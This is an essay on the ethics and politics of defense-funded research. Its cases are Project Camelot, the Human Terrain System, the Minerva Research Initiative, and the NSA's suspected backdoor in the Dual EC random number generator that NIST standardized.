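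The plan had serious scientific problems. SORO's consultants had collected about 800 hypotheses about internal war, and many contradicted one another. Some theorists blamed growing poverty, while others blamed rapid economic progress. Seymour Deitchman, who worked with JASON on the Vietnam barrier a year later, was overseeing counterinsurgency research at the Pentagon at the time. He read SORO's detailed plan in February 1965 and thought it circular, because SORO meant to gather data for models it had not yet devised. He was also alarmed that SORO wanted to start work on 21 countries by September. Deitchman (1976) writes in his memoir, *The Best-Laid Schemes*, that he and a colleague privately decided to have Camelot canceled if a planning conference in August did not produce a proper design.

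Deitchman had good reason, eleven years later, to distance himself from a fiasco, but he quotes the plan at length, and the quotations support his criticism. The sociologist Robert Nisbet was even harsher, writing that Camelot may have been the worst scientific project since King Canute dealt with the tides. Others admired it. William Goode, a sociologist who had turned down a place on the staff, called it the most significant research project of the past decade and said he would gladly give it ten years of his life. Goode may have been thinking more of the question than of SORO's plan for answering it. Judging by the plan, Camelot would probably have failed as science even if nobody in Chile had heard of it.

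### How Chile found out

Chile was not among the countries SORO planned to study. But on April 5, 1965, Camelot's director, the sociologist Rex Hopper, wrote to Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching in Santiago. Hopper offered him $2,000 to spend August at the planning conference and told him the Army was the sponsor.

Galtung refused to take part in Project Camelot. The journalist Lewis Diuguid went to Santiago the following year, and his *A Year After Camelot* (1966) quotes Galtung as saying that the Army's support was not his reason. Galtung thought the proposal smacked of "upper class management", with Americans studying Latin Americans to decide when to intervene, and he called it an insult to Latin America.

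At about the same time, Hugo Nutini, a Chilean-born anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was traveling to Chile on other business. SORO paid him part of a consulting fee in advance and asked him to find out informally whether Chilean scholars and officials might be interested in related research. He spoke to about 150 people. He falsely told scholars that the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, was paying for Camelot and that the eminent sociologists Robert Merton and Seymour Lipset had joined it. Rohde could not establish why he lied, but suggests he may have wanted to impress people or avoid attacks on the project.

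Galtung had meanwhile been telling Chilean colleagues who the real sponsor was. On April 23, Nutini had lunch with several of them at the invitation of a senior official of the University of Chile. Hunt, following Horowitz, writes that one guest, Edmundo Fuenzalida, let Nutini talk for half an hour and then asked him who was behind the project. Before Nutini could answer, Fuenzalida took SORO's letter from his briefcase and read out a Spanish translation.

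The scholars kept the matter among themselves for more than a month. Around June 1, Galtung and others discussed it with Chile's finance minister. Raúl Urzúa, who directed the sociology school at the Catholic University, gave his copy of the research plan to the Communist daily *El Siglo*. On June 12, the paper ran a story headlined "Yankees Study Invasion of Chile".

American marines had landed in the Dominican Republic only six weeks earlier, which made the headline easier to believe. Jorge Montes, a Communist deputy, told the Chilean Chamber of Deputies that Camelot was "a covert form of espionage" already under way in Chile and eight other countries. In fact, fieldwork had not begun anywhere, but after Nutini's lies, Chileans had little reason to believe an American denial.

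### The State Department's opportunity

The American ambassador to Chile, Ralph Dungan, complained that he had first read about Camelot in the Chilean press. He cabled Washington on June 14 to demand an explanation. The State Department already knew a good deal about the project. According to Deitchman, the Army had briefed its officials at least a dozen times since August 1964, and one of them had written in May to thank SORO for keeping them so well informed. A State Department social scientist also sat on Camelot's planning group.

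These contacts gave the State Department information but no power to stop the project. The department also had reasonable worries about the diplomatic risks. In May, it asked the Army to drop a proposed study of French-Canadian separatism that was likely to offend Canada, and the Army agreed on June 8. The department's larger grievance was that the Pentagon seemed to be taking over foreign policy. In 1965, the Pentagon had more than $20 million for social research, while the State Department's research bureau had $125,000.

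Allan Evans, the bureau's deputy director, told colleagues that the uproar let them act against a danger "we suspected but were unable to prove". On June 27, the *Washington Star* published a front-page story about the feud. It described Dungan's classified cable, so the information almost certainly came from the State Department. Senator Eugene McCarthy demanded an inquiry three days later. McNamara then canceled Camelot on the morning that a House subcommittee was due to begin hearings.

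Rohde concludes that rivalry between the State and Defense Departments ended Camelot, and that the social scientists' conduct had little to do with it. Her explanation fits the timing, since McNamara acted to avoid a public fight between the departments, and it fits what happened to the research afterward. But Nutini's conduct mattered a good deal, because the State Department had been unable to stop the project until his deception caused a scandal.

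### The research continues under other names

On July 9, the day after the cancellation, the Army gave SORO a new assignment called "Measurement of Predisposing Factors for Communist Inspired Insurgency". SORO's staff were to divide Camelot into small studies that seemed unconnected. The Army told them to explain each study's military purpose in internal documents, but to write anything outsiders might read in language that universities and foreign governments would accept.

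Nutini had apparently hidden Camelot's sponsor on his own initiative. In August, Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, made concealment official policy when he ordered the armed services to classify documents that implied American involvement in other countries' revolutions. Researchers could disclose an individual study, but not its connection to the larger purpose. Brown also suggested gathering data abroad through subcontractors, or even their subcontractors.

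SORO soon had projects in Colombia (Simpatico) and Peru (Task), according to an essay by the historian Ellen Herman, excerpted alongside Horowitz's documents. In 1966, SORO became the Center for Research in Social Systems. *Social Research and Counterinsurgency, Part II* notes that the center's program for the next fiscal year still listed several studies related to Camelot.

The researchers had less freedom after Camelot became notorious. Lyle McAlister, a subcontractor, said he had designed his work as he pleased until then, but that the Army then restricted his inquiries. SORO's staff could no longer discuss their program in public without the Army's permission, so they could not answer the accusations against them. Several senior people left, including two research directors within a few weeks of each other.

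### Who would check the next project?

On August 2, President Johnson told Secretary of State Dean Rusk to make sure that government-sponsored social research abroad was proper. The State Department created the Foreign Affairs Research Council, which reviewed studies that involved foreign travel, contact with foreigners or other sensitive activities. Grants to universities were exempt.

The council considered whether a study might embarrass the United States, and left others to judge its scientific merit and its value to the sponsor. In its first two years, the council reviewed 284 studies and rejected six. In the first year, it attached conditions to 40 percent of the studies it reviewed, typically a higher level of classification or closer coordination with American officials abroad. Classification made sense to diplomats because a secret study was less likely to cause another scandal.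 But secrecy also made it harder for the people studied and other scholars to find out who was behind the research.

Many American social scientists were angrier about this review than about Camelot. The anthropologist George Murdock called it "a dagger aimed at the integrity and independence of the behavioral scientist". Goode argued that nobody would believe researchers were independent if the government had approved their work in advance.

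Murdock sat on a new committee of the National Academy of Sciences that Brown had requested in July. Brown mainly wanted advice on making Pentagon research acceptable to foreign governments and scholars, and noted that the wording of a task could determine whether they accepted it. His office gave the committee more than $40,000 in its first year, while the State Department gave much less. When State began drafting its review rules without the Pentagon, Deitchman asked the Academy to intervene, and it did. The members probably believed what they said about censorship, since scholars unconnected to the committee said the same. But they were defending their main sponsor's interests against another department, which made their objections less persuasive.

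The House subcommittee was also sympathetic to social science. It blamed the government's poor coordination of research and recommended giving the field more money and official standing. In a passage Hunt quotes, Nisbet marveled that officials seemed to love the behavioral sciences "not despite but, apparently, because of their sins".

Anthropologists responded more critically than other American scholars, perhaps because they depended most on the trust of people abroad. In November 1965, the fellows of the American Anthropological Association voted to study the profession's relations with its sponsors. A year later, they endorsed a statement that anthropologists should avoid clandestine intelligence work and never use their profession as a cover for it. The statement warned that Pentagon money could bring secrecy and restrictions on research, but also urged members to make more of their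 work available to the government. Fuller, in *Letter in Protest of SORO*, says the association banned clandestine work. Rohde is more cautious, since the association never made its code binding. No American professional association publicly condemned Camelot, which dismayed scholars in Latin America.

American University cut its ties with the renamed office in 1969, by which time opposition to military research on campuses had grown much stronger. Rohde describes how the growing divide between academic and military social scientists led to for-profit research companies that paid little attention to academic opinion. The break freed the university from responsibility for the Army's research, but it probably also left the office's researchers with fewer colleagues nearby to object to a bad study.

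### Which faults would disclosure have cured?

Camelot had four separate faults, though critics often attacked it as a single scandal. Nutini hid the sponsor, which was the only fault that disclosure alone would have fixed. SORO built the research question around the Army's interest in stability. The findings could have harmed the people studied, and the scandal hurt researchers who had nothing to do with the project.

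SORO shared the blame for the concealment because it had sent Nutini, without telling the embassy, to speak for a project on which he had no clear position. SORO's defenders blamed Nutini alone, and Hopper's letter, which named the Army, partly supports them. If Nutini had told the truth, Chilean scholars could have refused at the start, as Galtung and Urzúa did once they knew what the project was.

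Disclosing who funded Camelot would not have changed its research question. When Deitchman learned that Hopper had sent Galtung the official description, he checked the wording and saw that Camelot aimed to "predict and influence politically significant aspects of social change". He realized at once that research in Latin America was in trouble. Galtung knew who was paying and still objected, because the researchers would study Latin American unrest from the point of view of American interests. They were to ask how a government could prevent a revolution, which assumes that it should, and were much less likely to ask when a revolution might leave people better off.

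The sociologist Jessie Bernard, who worked on Camelot, defended its purpose in a November 1965 letter to *The American Sociologist*, writing that people could achieve by peaceful means "the goals sought by violence". The political scientist Gabriel Almond, whose work SORO had cited in its research design, defended Camelot on different grounds, telling Congress in 1966 that it was "a straightforward basic study of social systems" and their stability.

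These defenses are hard to reconcile. If Camelot was meant to replace violent change with peaceful change, it had a political purpose, and someone had to decide which changes to encourage. Almond's description avoids this problem, but in its task statement SORO promised the Army help in planning "advisory and assistance operations in developing nations". Bernard was probably right about her colleagues' hopes. SORO had written of relieving the causes of unrest, and several of its researchers wanted to make foreign policy less violent. But they could not make the Army use the results that way, just as JASON could not make the Pentagon stop bombing North Vietnam once it had the barrier.

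Bernard and Almond also differed over who should supervise such work. Rohde lists Bernard's letter among the objections to the State Department's review, while Almond gave the review lukewarm support, even though he thought the department backward about science. Almond's seems the stronger position for a sponsor's critics to consider, because researchers' good intentions are a poor substitute for an outside check. However, the council he supported checked only whether research might cause embarrassment.

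Nobody was interviewed for Camelot, so the harm to the people it meant to study remained a risk, though a serious one. SORO wanted to know about political parties, how the police and army were organized, and why people were discontented. A government could use such information to correct injustices or to find and suppress its opponents. Wilfred Cantwell Smith, a scholar of religion at McGill University, had raised this danger in 1960 in a letter to American University's president, protesting SORO's use of anthropology to manipulate people. SORO's technical director, Earl De Long, drafted a reply arguing that anyone could misuse any anthropological research. He was right, but most anthropologists do not work for an army that has told them how it hopes to use their findings. Villagers who know that an army is funding the research can refuse to be interviewed, but they can't stop the army from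 using their neighbors' answers.

Camelot immediately harmed researchers who had no part in it. In July 1965, the Chamber of Deputies denounced Dale Johnson, an American who was studying Chilean industrialists, for "Yankee espionage". *El Siglo* published a questionnaire that another American had used for his doctoral thesis on the Chilean armed forces. Mario Planet, who headed the University of Chile's journalism school, had to cancel an opinion survey because too few people would cooperate. Diuguid found that more people were refusing to answer the remaining polls, especially educated people. In a survey that August, only 16 percent of respondents had heard of Camelot, but they were the best educated, and all of them condemned it.

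The damage was smaller than many people had feared. Chile did not bar American researchers, and Dungan said a year later that the consequences had been less severe than he expected. Honesty about the sponsor would have reduced the damage further, since Nutini's lies gave Chileans a reason to doubt what other Americans told them about their funding. But even an openly funded Army study of revolution could have made people wary of later American researchers.

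The suspicion lasted for years. In 1974, the North American Congress on Latin America, an activist research group, alleged that Camelot had continued in secret and that Peace Corps volunteers in Chile had unknowingly gathered data for it on behalf of the CIA. Rohde found no evidence that the CIA was involved in Camelot, but the Pentagon's decision to hide the later studies had made such allegations hard to disprove.

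## Did later defense funding of social science do better?

After the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, the Pentagon again wanted social scientists to help it understand foreign societies. It started two programs with nearly opposite designs. The Human Terrain System, begun in 2007, sent researchers into the field with combat brigades. The Minerva Research Initiative, begun in 2008, gave universities grants for unclassified research. Minerva avoided the deception that had ruined Project Camelot, and most of its researchers seem to have kept their colleagues' respect, but the Pentagon closed it in 2025.

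### Interviews with an armed escort

The Army's first Human Terrain Team went to eastern Afghanistan in February 2007. Each team had five to nine people, usually a leader with military experience, one or two civilian social scientists, and analysts who knew the language or the region. It worked for the commander of a brigade, a unit of several thousand soldiers. Team members asked villagers, officials and elders about things like land disputes, prices and who had authority locally, then advised the commander on how people would probably react to his plans. That September, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates approved $40 million to extend the program to all American combat brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan.

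Researchers who interview people normally need their informed consent, which means explaining who they are and how they will use the answers, and leaving the person free to refuse. Human Terrain interviewers usually arrived with a patrol. Many wore uniforms and some carried weapons. A villager could reasonably fear that refusing would look suspicious to the soldiers, or that talking would look like collaboration to the insurgents. The interviewers also couldn't honestly promise how the Army would use the answers, because the brigade's staff also planned raids and arrests. Unlike the Chilean scholars, who at first couldn't tell who the sponsor was, Afghans could see it from the soldiers' presence, but that presence also made it hard to refuse.

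In October 2007, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association (AAA) formally disapproved of the program. Besides the problem of consent, the board worried that anthropologists in a war zone could not always make clear who they were, and that their duty to their unit could conflict with their duty not to harm the people they interviewed. It also worried that commanders might use information from the interviews to choose targets, and that people elsewhere would assume any anthropologist worked for the American military, which would endanger researchers outside the program.

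The program's best-known defender was its senior social scientist, the anthropologist Montgomery McFate. She and others argued that soldiers who understand a district use less force there, so keeping anthropologists away would lead to more deaths. They said that the teams did not pick targets and that nobody had to talk to them. Colonel Martin Schweitzer, who commanded the brigade with the first team, said that his combat operations had fallen by 60 percent since the team arrived.

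The argument about saving lives is a serious one, and it resembles Freeman Dyson's reason for staying in JASON. But Schweitzer's figure was a commander's estimate, and many other things could have changed the amount of fighting in those months. The assurance about targets was also weaker than it seemed, because the social scientists could decline to name anyone but did not control how the rest of the brigade's staff used their reports.

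An AAA commission reported on the program in 2009. It found that the Army had never settled whether the teams were doing research, gathering intelligence or advising. No outside board reviewed the interviews, although one would have at a university. The commission concluded that fieldwork could not count as legitimate professional anthropology when a military mission set the questions, the work had no outside review and the people interviewed might feel coerced. It had said two years earlier that working for security agencies was not wrong in itself, so its objection was to the way this program worked. But the AAA doesn't license anthropologists and could not stop anyone from joining, and many of the teams' social scientists came from other fields.

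Three of the program's social scientists died. Bombs killed Michael Bhatia in Afghanistan and Nicole Suveges in Iraq in 2008. That November, a man whom Paula Loyd was interviewing in an Afghan village set her on fire, and she died in January 2009. The Army kept the program going for more than five years after Loyd died and spent more than $700 million on it in all. The program closed in September 2014, when troops were leaving Afghanistan and the Army saw no further need for the teams. This differs from a 2020 radio report carried by WGBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, which described the program as ending "in disaster" after researchers' deaths. The AAA's disapproval may have made recruiting harder, but the program lasted about as long as commanders had a use for it.

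### Grants for research that anyone could read

Gates, who had expanded the Human Terrain System, promised that Minerva would be different. In a 2008 speech to the Association of American Universities, he pledged "complete openness and rigid adherence to academic freedom and integrity". He ruled out even the label "sensitive but unclassified", which agencies use to restrict documents that are not secret, and said he wanted a range of views, including criticism of the Pentagon.

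The AAA responded much more mildly to Minerva than to the Human Terrain System. It did not ask Gates to drop the program, but it wrote to the White House budget office that the money should go through an agency with long experience of peer review, such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), because the Pentagon could not ensure rigorous reviews of its own. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Minerva Research Initiative* (2020), the Pentagon partly met this request by signing an agreement with the NSF to choose reviewers and winning proposals together. Their joint competition produced 18 grants in 2010.

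The Pentagon was already awarding Minerva grants by itself. Its own first call for proposals offered $50 million over five years, compared with $8 million in the call that NSF ran. NSF's involvement may have reassured some researchers, but its partnership with the Pentagon ended after one round because the agencies found their ways of awarding and managing grants too hard to combine.

After that, the Pentagon ran the whole competition. It published a list of topics each year, and researchers could first send in a short summary of their idea, called a white paper. Officials invited researchers with the best white papers to write full proposals. In 2018, the program received 192 white papers and 52 full proposals. Each panel of four or five reviewers typically included some outside academics and at least one Pentagon employee, whereas NSF's panels consist mainly of academics. The panels ranked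 the proposals they thought worth funding, and officials made the final choice, according to the National Academies committee.

The published criteria gave equal weight to scientific merit and to relevance to the Pentagon's interests. In practice, according to the committee, reviewers judged merit first and could use relevance to decide between equally good proposals. Until 2017, the Secretary of Defense's staff chose the topics and projects, and the research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force had little say. From 2017, those offices suggested topics and helped judge proposals, though everyone who set the topics still worked for the Pentagon. The change probably brought the program closer to ordinary academic research, because the research offices cared less than the policy staff about immediate usefulness.

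Minerva was open to researchers of any nationality, and the money went to their universities. Grantees had to name the program in everything they published from the work and state that the views were not necessarily the Pentagon's. A rule like this would have made Camelot's deception much harder.

The rules on publication eventually became less open than Gates had promised. He had said that Minerva would have no "sensitive but unclassified" category. But the call for proposals that the Department of Defense issued in late 2024 required grantees to give an official an electronic copy of every publication before its release, so that the Pentagon could check it for sensitive information. Because the research was unclassified, the official would presumably be looking for information in the category Gates had ruled out. The clause sets no time limit for the check, but it is weaker than full prepublication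 review because it does not expressly let the official cut anything. Nothing suggests that the Pentagon used it to suppress a finding.

Minerva's grantees also had to get ethical approval that the Human Terrain teams did without. A Pentagon official had to confirm that research on people met the federal rules before it could begin, and a university board normally had to approve it too. In the National Academies' survey, 22 percent of grantees who had also held NSF grants were less satisfied with Minerva's ethical review process than with NSF's, a larger share than for any other part of the program. The delays were a real problem, and the committee recommended reducing them. But the reviews gave the people being studied some protection that did not depend on the researcher's good intentions.

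### Did defense money carry a stigma?

The Pentagon asked the National Academies to evaluate Minerva's first decade. The committee hired NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, to survey the lead researchers for all the grants it could identify from 2008 to 2017. Of 102 researchers, 76 completed the survey in the late summer and autumn of 2018. NORC also invited the officials who manage research grants at 222 universities to take a separate survey, and 88 did.

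Grantees were asked what difficulties they faced in unclassified security research that they did not face in other work. According to the National Academies, 12 percent mentioned criticism from colleagues over Pentagon funding. That is about nine people, the same number who mentioned burdensome ethical review. Another 7 percent said people were reluctant to take part in research by an American or a Pentagon grantee. The largest group, 22 percent, reported no special difficulties.

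The university officials reported similar attitudes. In the National Academies survey, 66 percent thought that most people at their institution viewed unclassified security research favorably, and 11 percent thought most viewed it unfavorably. When NORC asked about social science faculty, 49 percent said those faculty viewed it favorably, 11 percent said unfavorably, and 40 percent did not know.

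These figures are low for a program that began amid so much protest, so Minerva grantees probably weren't widely shunned. But the figures probably understate the stigma. The question to grantees was open-ended, so the figure includes only those who mentioned colleagues' criticism unprompted, and 21 percent skipped the question. The university officials were reporting other people's opinions, and their job is to help bring in grants. Three-quarters of them knew little or nothing about Minerva.

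The larger gap is that NORC's survey left out rejected applicants, because the Pentagon treated their names as confidential, and researchers who had never applied. It therefore missed anyone who stayed away for fear of what colleagues would think. Pentagon staff told the National Academies committee that young researchers might be more cautious than senior ones about taking defense money. Anthropologists, the program's most prominent early critics, hardly appear among the grantees. Only six of the 102 lead researchers had doctorates in the group of fields that included anthropology, demography, criminology and geography, compared with 53 in political science. Some of that imbalance must come from the topics, which suit political scientists better, but the AAA's opposition may have contributed.

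The grantees' published work was good by the usual academic measures. The National Academies committee found citation rankings for the journals that published 138 of their articles, and 46 percent of those articles were in journals ranked in the top tenth of their field. Journal rankings are a crude guide to the quality of any one article, and the committee had no comparison group of researchers without Minerva money. But editors and referees with no stake in the Pentagon's program had judged the work and accepted it. The Human Terrain teams' reports went to commanders and rarely received such independent review.

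Openness seems to have helped protect Minerva's researchers, because their colleagues could read the results, see who had paid and criticize the methods. The comparison with the Human Terrain System can't prove this. Minerva's researchers, unlike the Human Terrain System's, did not accompany patrols, and that alone would have spared them the most serious objections. Openness did not satisfy everyone, and the remaining critics had a different complaint.

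### Can money steer a field when every result is public?

Even if grantees publish everything they find, the sponsor chooses which questions to fund. Over time, scholars may move toward those questions and students may train in them, until other questions seem unimportant. This can happen without any researcher lying, hiding anything or changing a conclusion.

The historian Joy Rohde, who also studied Camelot, made this argument about Minerva in an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. She distinguished between a single project, where a researcher may be entirely free, and the field as a whole. Gates's promise of academic freedom covered individual projects but could not resolve concerns about the field, because the Pentagon had created Minerva to learn about regions of "strategic importance to the U.S." and would naturally fund research that served this purpose.

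Rohde's main historical example is the study of international relations. Between the First World War and the late 1940s, scholars such as Quincy Wright at the University of Chicago used money from philanthropists to study the obstacles to world peace. During the Cold War, researchers at military-funded institutes asked what the next war might be like and how to threaten force effectively. Peace research had little money and became marginal. Rohde draws on the historian Paul Edwards, who argued that military sponsors did not have to direct research in detail, since a grant program could point scholars toward a general problem. Some scholars only pretended to care about the military problem to get the money.

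The history suggests that defense funding influenced what scholars studied, but it is hard to say how much. Many scholars would have studied nuclear war whoever was paying, because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. Scholars who pretend to care about military problems also have some freedom to work on what they like, which would weaken the funders' influence.

*The Minerva Controversy; a Cautionary Tale*, an essay from an online forum of the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit that supports research, summarizes more dramatic objections from other critics of Minerva. Hugh Gusterson compared Minerva to the tobacco industry's funding of health research, and Catherine Lutz wrote that under defense funding "whole subfields have atrophied and others metastasized". The essay objects that nobody can calmly debate the costs and benefits of something described as a cancer. It also cites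 Camelot as evidence that military money does not make scholars obedient. At a Camelot conference in 1965, the sociologist James Coleman presented a mathematical model of how countries change, based on economic self-interest. Amitai Etzioni and Fredric Du Bow attacked it for ignoring influences from abroad and for its underlying conservatism.

This is good evidence that the Army did not control its researchers' answers, but much weaker evidence that it did not control their questions. Coleman and his critics disagreed over how to explain political change in other countries, which was what the Army wanted explained. Johan Galtung had objected to Camelot's question, and their argument over models does not address that objection.

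The National Academies' survey offers some evidence that Minerva influenced what people studied. Of the grantees, 76 percent said it had greatly increased their opportunities to pursue new directions related to the security topics it funded, and another 20 percent said it had somewhat increased them. 82 percent thought it had increased the number of social scientists interested in security research. The committee reasonably treated these answers as signs of success, given the program's aims, but they are also what we would expect if Rohde is right. Since the committee could not tell what these researchers would have studied without Minerva, the figures show only that grantees believed it had made a difference.

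Minerva was also too small to redirect whole disciplines. Its budget was usually between $20 million and $22 million a year. According to Rohde, the Pentagon spent $40 million on social science other than psychology in 1967, which would be several hundred million dollars today. Social scientists also had fewer other sources of funding then. Minerva could probably shift the interests of some political scientists who were already close to security studies, but it was much less likely to have the effect critics feared on sociology or anthropology.

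Defense funding could still have a strong influence on a narrow subject, where one funder pays for most of the work. In the 2024 call for proposals, the Pentagon said it was particularly interested in research that supported its current National Defense Strategy. Some topics, such as how to prevent mass atrocities, would have suited almost any funder. Others, such as what determines a country's or an army's "will-to-fight", reflected a military point of view. The call also invited research on how foreign rivals weaken other societies through disinformation and economic pressure. A scholar who wanted to study American influence in the same terms would have had to argue that this fitted the topic.

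Better peer review would not solve this problem, because NSF's reviewers can only choose among proposals on the topics the sponsor selected. A variety of funders is a more promising remedy. Gabriel Almond told Congress in 1966, according to the SSRC essay, that dependence on a single source of money restricted science more than any one sponsor's politics did. Rohde also wants lasting support for international research that does not have to serve security aims, though she admits that Congress has never been eager to pay for it. The White House's 2021 budget proposed eliminating Minerva and also cutting NSF's social science directorate by 9 percent (Social Science Space, *Minerva Initiative Seems Likely to Avoid Untimely Death*, 2020), so scholars who opposed defense money could not assume that civilian money would replace it.

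### The Pentagon loses interest

The Pentagon first announced in February 2020 that it would end Minerva. A report carried by WGBH quoted the Pentagon as saying it was eliminating the program "to align more directly with the Department's modernization priorities", which then included hypersonic missiles. The anthropologist David Price, who has long studied his discipline's military ties, summed up the decision as "Less money for humans, more money for robots". Minerva belonged to the research and engineering office, which had dropped JASON's contract the year before.

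The National Academies' recent favorable evaluation evidently did not persuade the officials who proposed the cut. The evaluation helps explain why. The committee found that many people in the Pentagon did not know what Minerva did. There was no central list of its grants, so an official who wanted an expert on some country had to ask around. The program's office consisted of one deputy director, and for several years before that an interim director had given it a fifth of her time. The Army had stopped supporting new grants in 2018, partly because the policy staff had dominated the program for so long. About three in ten grantees said that Minerva had not increased their contact with the military services or other Pentagon staff.

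Few officials used Minerva's research, so the program had few defenders when someone wanted its money. This was partly unavoidable, because Minerva was meant to fund basic research, which seldom answers an official's immediate questions. The Human Terrain System had the opposite problem. Its advice went directly to commanders who had asked for it, and the Army kept paying for the program through seven years of criticism.

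Minerva survived in 2020 because Congress makes the final decision on the budget. By late 2024, the Pentagon was planning about 15 new grants worth up to $30 million. Full applications were due on February 28, 2025, and the work was to begin that June. On March 7, the Pentagon announced that it was scrapping its social science research and would stop funding 91 studies, on subjects including migration, climate change and social trends. It expected to save more than $30 million in the first year. It cited fiscal responsibility and the need to concentrate on military technology and fighting wars.

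Evans, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, described the result that April in *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again*. His team had lost three Pentagon projects, including an Army-funded study of how predictions about AI influence defense policy. The Pentagon told the team that the work "no longer effectuates the program's goals or agency priorities". Evans pointed out that $30 million is trivial beside the cost overruns on single weapons programs, which can reach tens of billions of dollars. He had an obvious interest in saving the program, but the comparison is sound and makes it hard to accept cost as the main reason. The change in priorities explains more. Evans quoted the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the department "does not do climate crap".

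The Pentagon ended the studies as a group and did not accuse the researchers of bad work or disloyalty, so this does not look like punishment for a particular finding. The researchers could still publish what they had finished, whereas JASON cannot publish a report that its sponsor dislikes. But unfinished projects lost their funding, which affected more people than the professors in charge. In the National Academies' survey, the typical grant had involved four graduate students and one postdoctoral researcher.

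Congress was also less able to help in 2025 than in 2020. In 2020, lawmakers had months to reject a cut that the White House had proposed for the following year, but in 2025 the Pentagon canceled grants that were already running. Evans argued that the cancellations might violate the laws that had authorized the money, and asked Congress to protect the program from the executive branch. JASON's experience after 2019 suggests that Congress can offer only limited protection.

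Following the sponsor's interests did not protect researchers either. The Pentagon included "Cultural Resilience, Climate, and Human Security in Oceania" among the six topics in Minerva's last call for proposals. Scholars shaped their proposals to fit that topic, and a week after the deadline the Pentagon announced that it no longer funded such work.

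## What happens when a security agency shapes a profession's standards?

The Pentagon decided which research Minerva funded, but it did not write social scientists' professional rules. In two other cases, people from security agencies did help write a profession's rules. In 2005, an American Psychological Association (APA) task force dominated by people with military and intelligence ties wrote the ethical guidance for psychologists at interrogations. In 2006, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, approved an encryption standard with a component that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed, very probably so that it could break the encryption. The reputations of the APA and NIST gave these documents credibility, and both organizations later had to win back trust.

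### Two unexplained constants

NIST, the Commerce Department agency that now also houses CAISI, sets encryption standards for unclassified federal computer systems. Companies around the world also use these standards. A 2002 law directs NIST to consult the NSA, which employs far more cryptographers than NIST does. But the NSA intercepts other countries' communications, so it can benefit when a standard has a weakness that only it knows about.

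The NSA's advice was sometimes very good. In the 1970s, the agency changed part of the Data Encryption Standard without explaining why, and years later outside researchers realized that the change blocked an attack they hadn't known about at the time. The NSA also pushed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every possible key. NIST's predecessor accepted both changes.

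Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict a computer's secret keys can read its messages. The computer collects a little true randomness, and a pseudorandom number generator stretches it into a long series of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and updates it at every step. Anyone who learns the state can calculate the later outputs.

The NSA's generator, Dual EC DRBG (Dual EC), uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a rule for adding points on such a curve, and adding s copies of P gives the point sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP. When the generator's state is s, it takes the horizontal coordinate of sQ, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the rest. The horizontal coordinate of sP becomes the next state.

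Suppose whoever chose the points P and Q knows a number d for which P = dQ. Nobody else can practically find d from P and Q. Given one output, the attacker who knows d can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and get a short list of candidates for sQ. Multiplying the right one by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and therefore the next state. The attacker can use a little more output to identify the right candidate and then predict what follows.

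Web servers send some random numbers openly when they set up a secure connection, then use others as secret keys, so an eavesdropper can get the output needed for this attack. The real d has never become public. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes how the three and other researchers replaced the points in four software libraries with points for which they did know d. A small research cluster needed less than three seconds to recover the state from one library and about an hour for another.

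### Nine years of warnings

In October 2004, the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, an industry colleague working on the same standard, where Q, a constant in the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator, came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that they could have generated Q in a way that made such a private key much harder to know, but that the NSA had blocked the idea and he "was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey later wrote that he had not understood why this mattered.

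NIST was drafting the standard alongside an industry committee called X9, whose members learned of the possible back door in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices already used them. NIST added instructions for generating other points but advised against doing so, and a product could get federal certification only with the NSA's points. This made it hard for a company to both protect its customers from the possible back door and sell certified products to the government.

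In early 2006, researchers in Norway and the Netherlands gave another reason to reject the generator by showing that its output was biased. NIST could have fixed this by discarding more of each output, which would also have made the back door impractical to use. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST published the standard that June without it.

In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, gave the public warning in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They pointed out that the standard did not state how its designers had derived Q, and showed how someone who knew the secret number could use it, but they did not accuse anyone of having done so. That November, the security writer Schneier (2007) told readers not to use the generator "under any circumstances" in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*. NIST wrote to him that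 it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard.

Most cryptographers thought the matter was over, because they could not imagine anyone choosing a generator that was biased and thousands of times slower than the alternatives. But in September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA program to weaken commercial encryption. The *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft standard.

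By then, more than 50 certified products included Dual EC, and it was the default generator in a software library from RSA Security, a leading encryption company. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive side, offered an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said the NSA wanted the generator for its own use and had told NIST that nobody else would choose it because "it looks ugly, it's really slow". This could explain why the NSA asked for certification, but not the reported payment to RSA or the instruction to Johnson. George also said that no critic had met his challenge to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in real life, but Bernstein and his colleagues had posted their results the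 month before.

### What did the outside reviewers find?

NIST asked its standing advisory board to review how it made encryption standards, and the board recruited seven experts from universities, industry and another standards body. The Federal Advisory Committee Act barred the seven from writing a joint report, so each wrote a separate one, which let readers see exactly where the experts disagreed. Their reports appear in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

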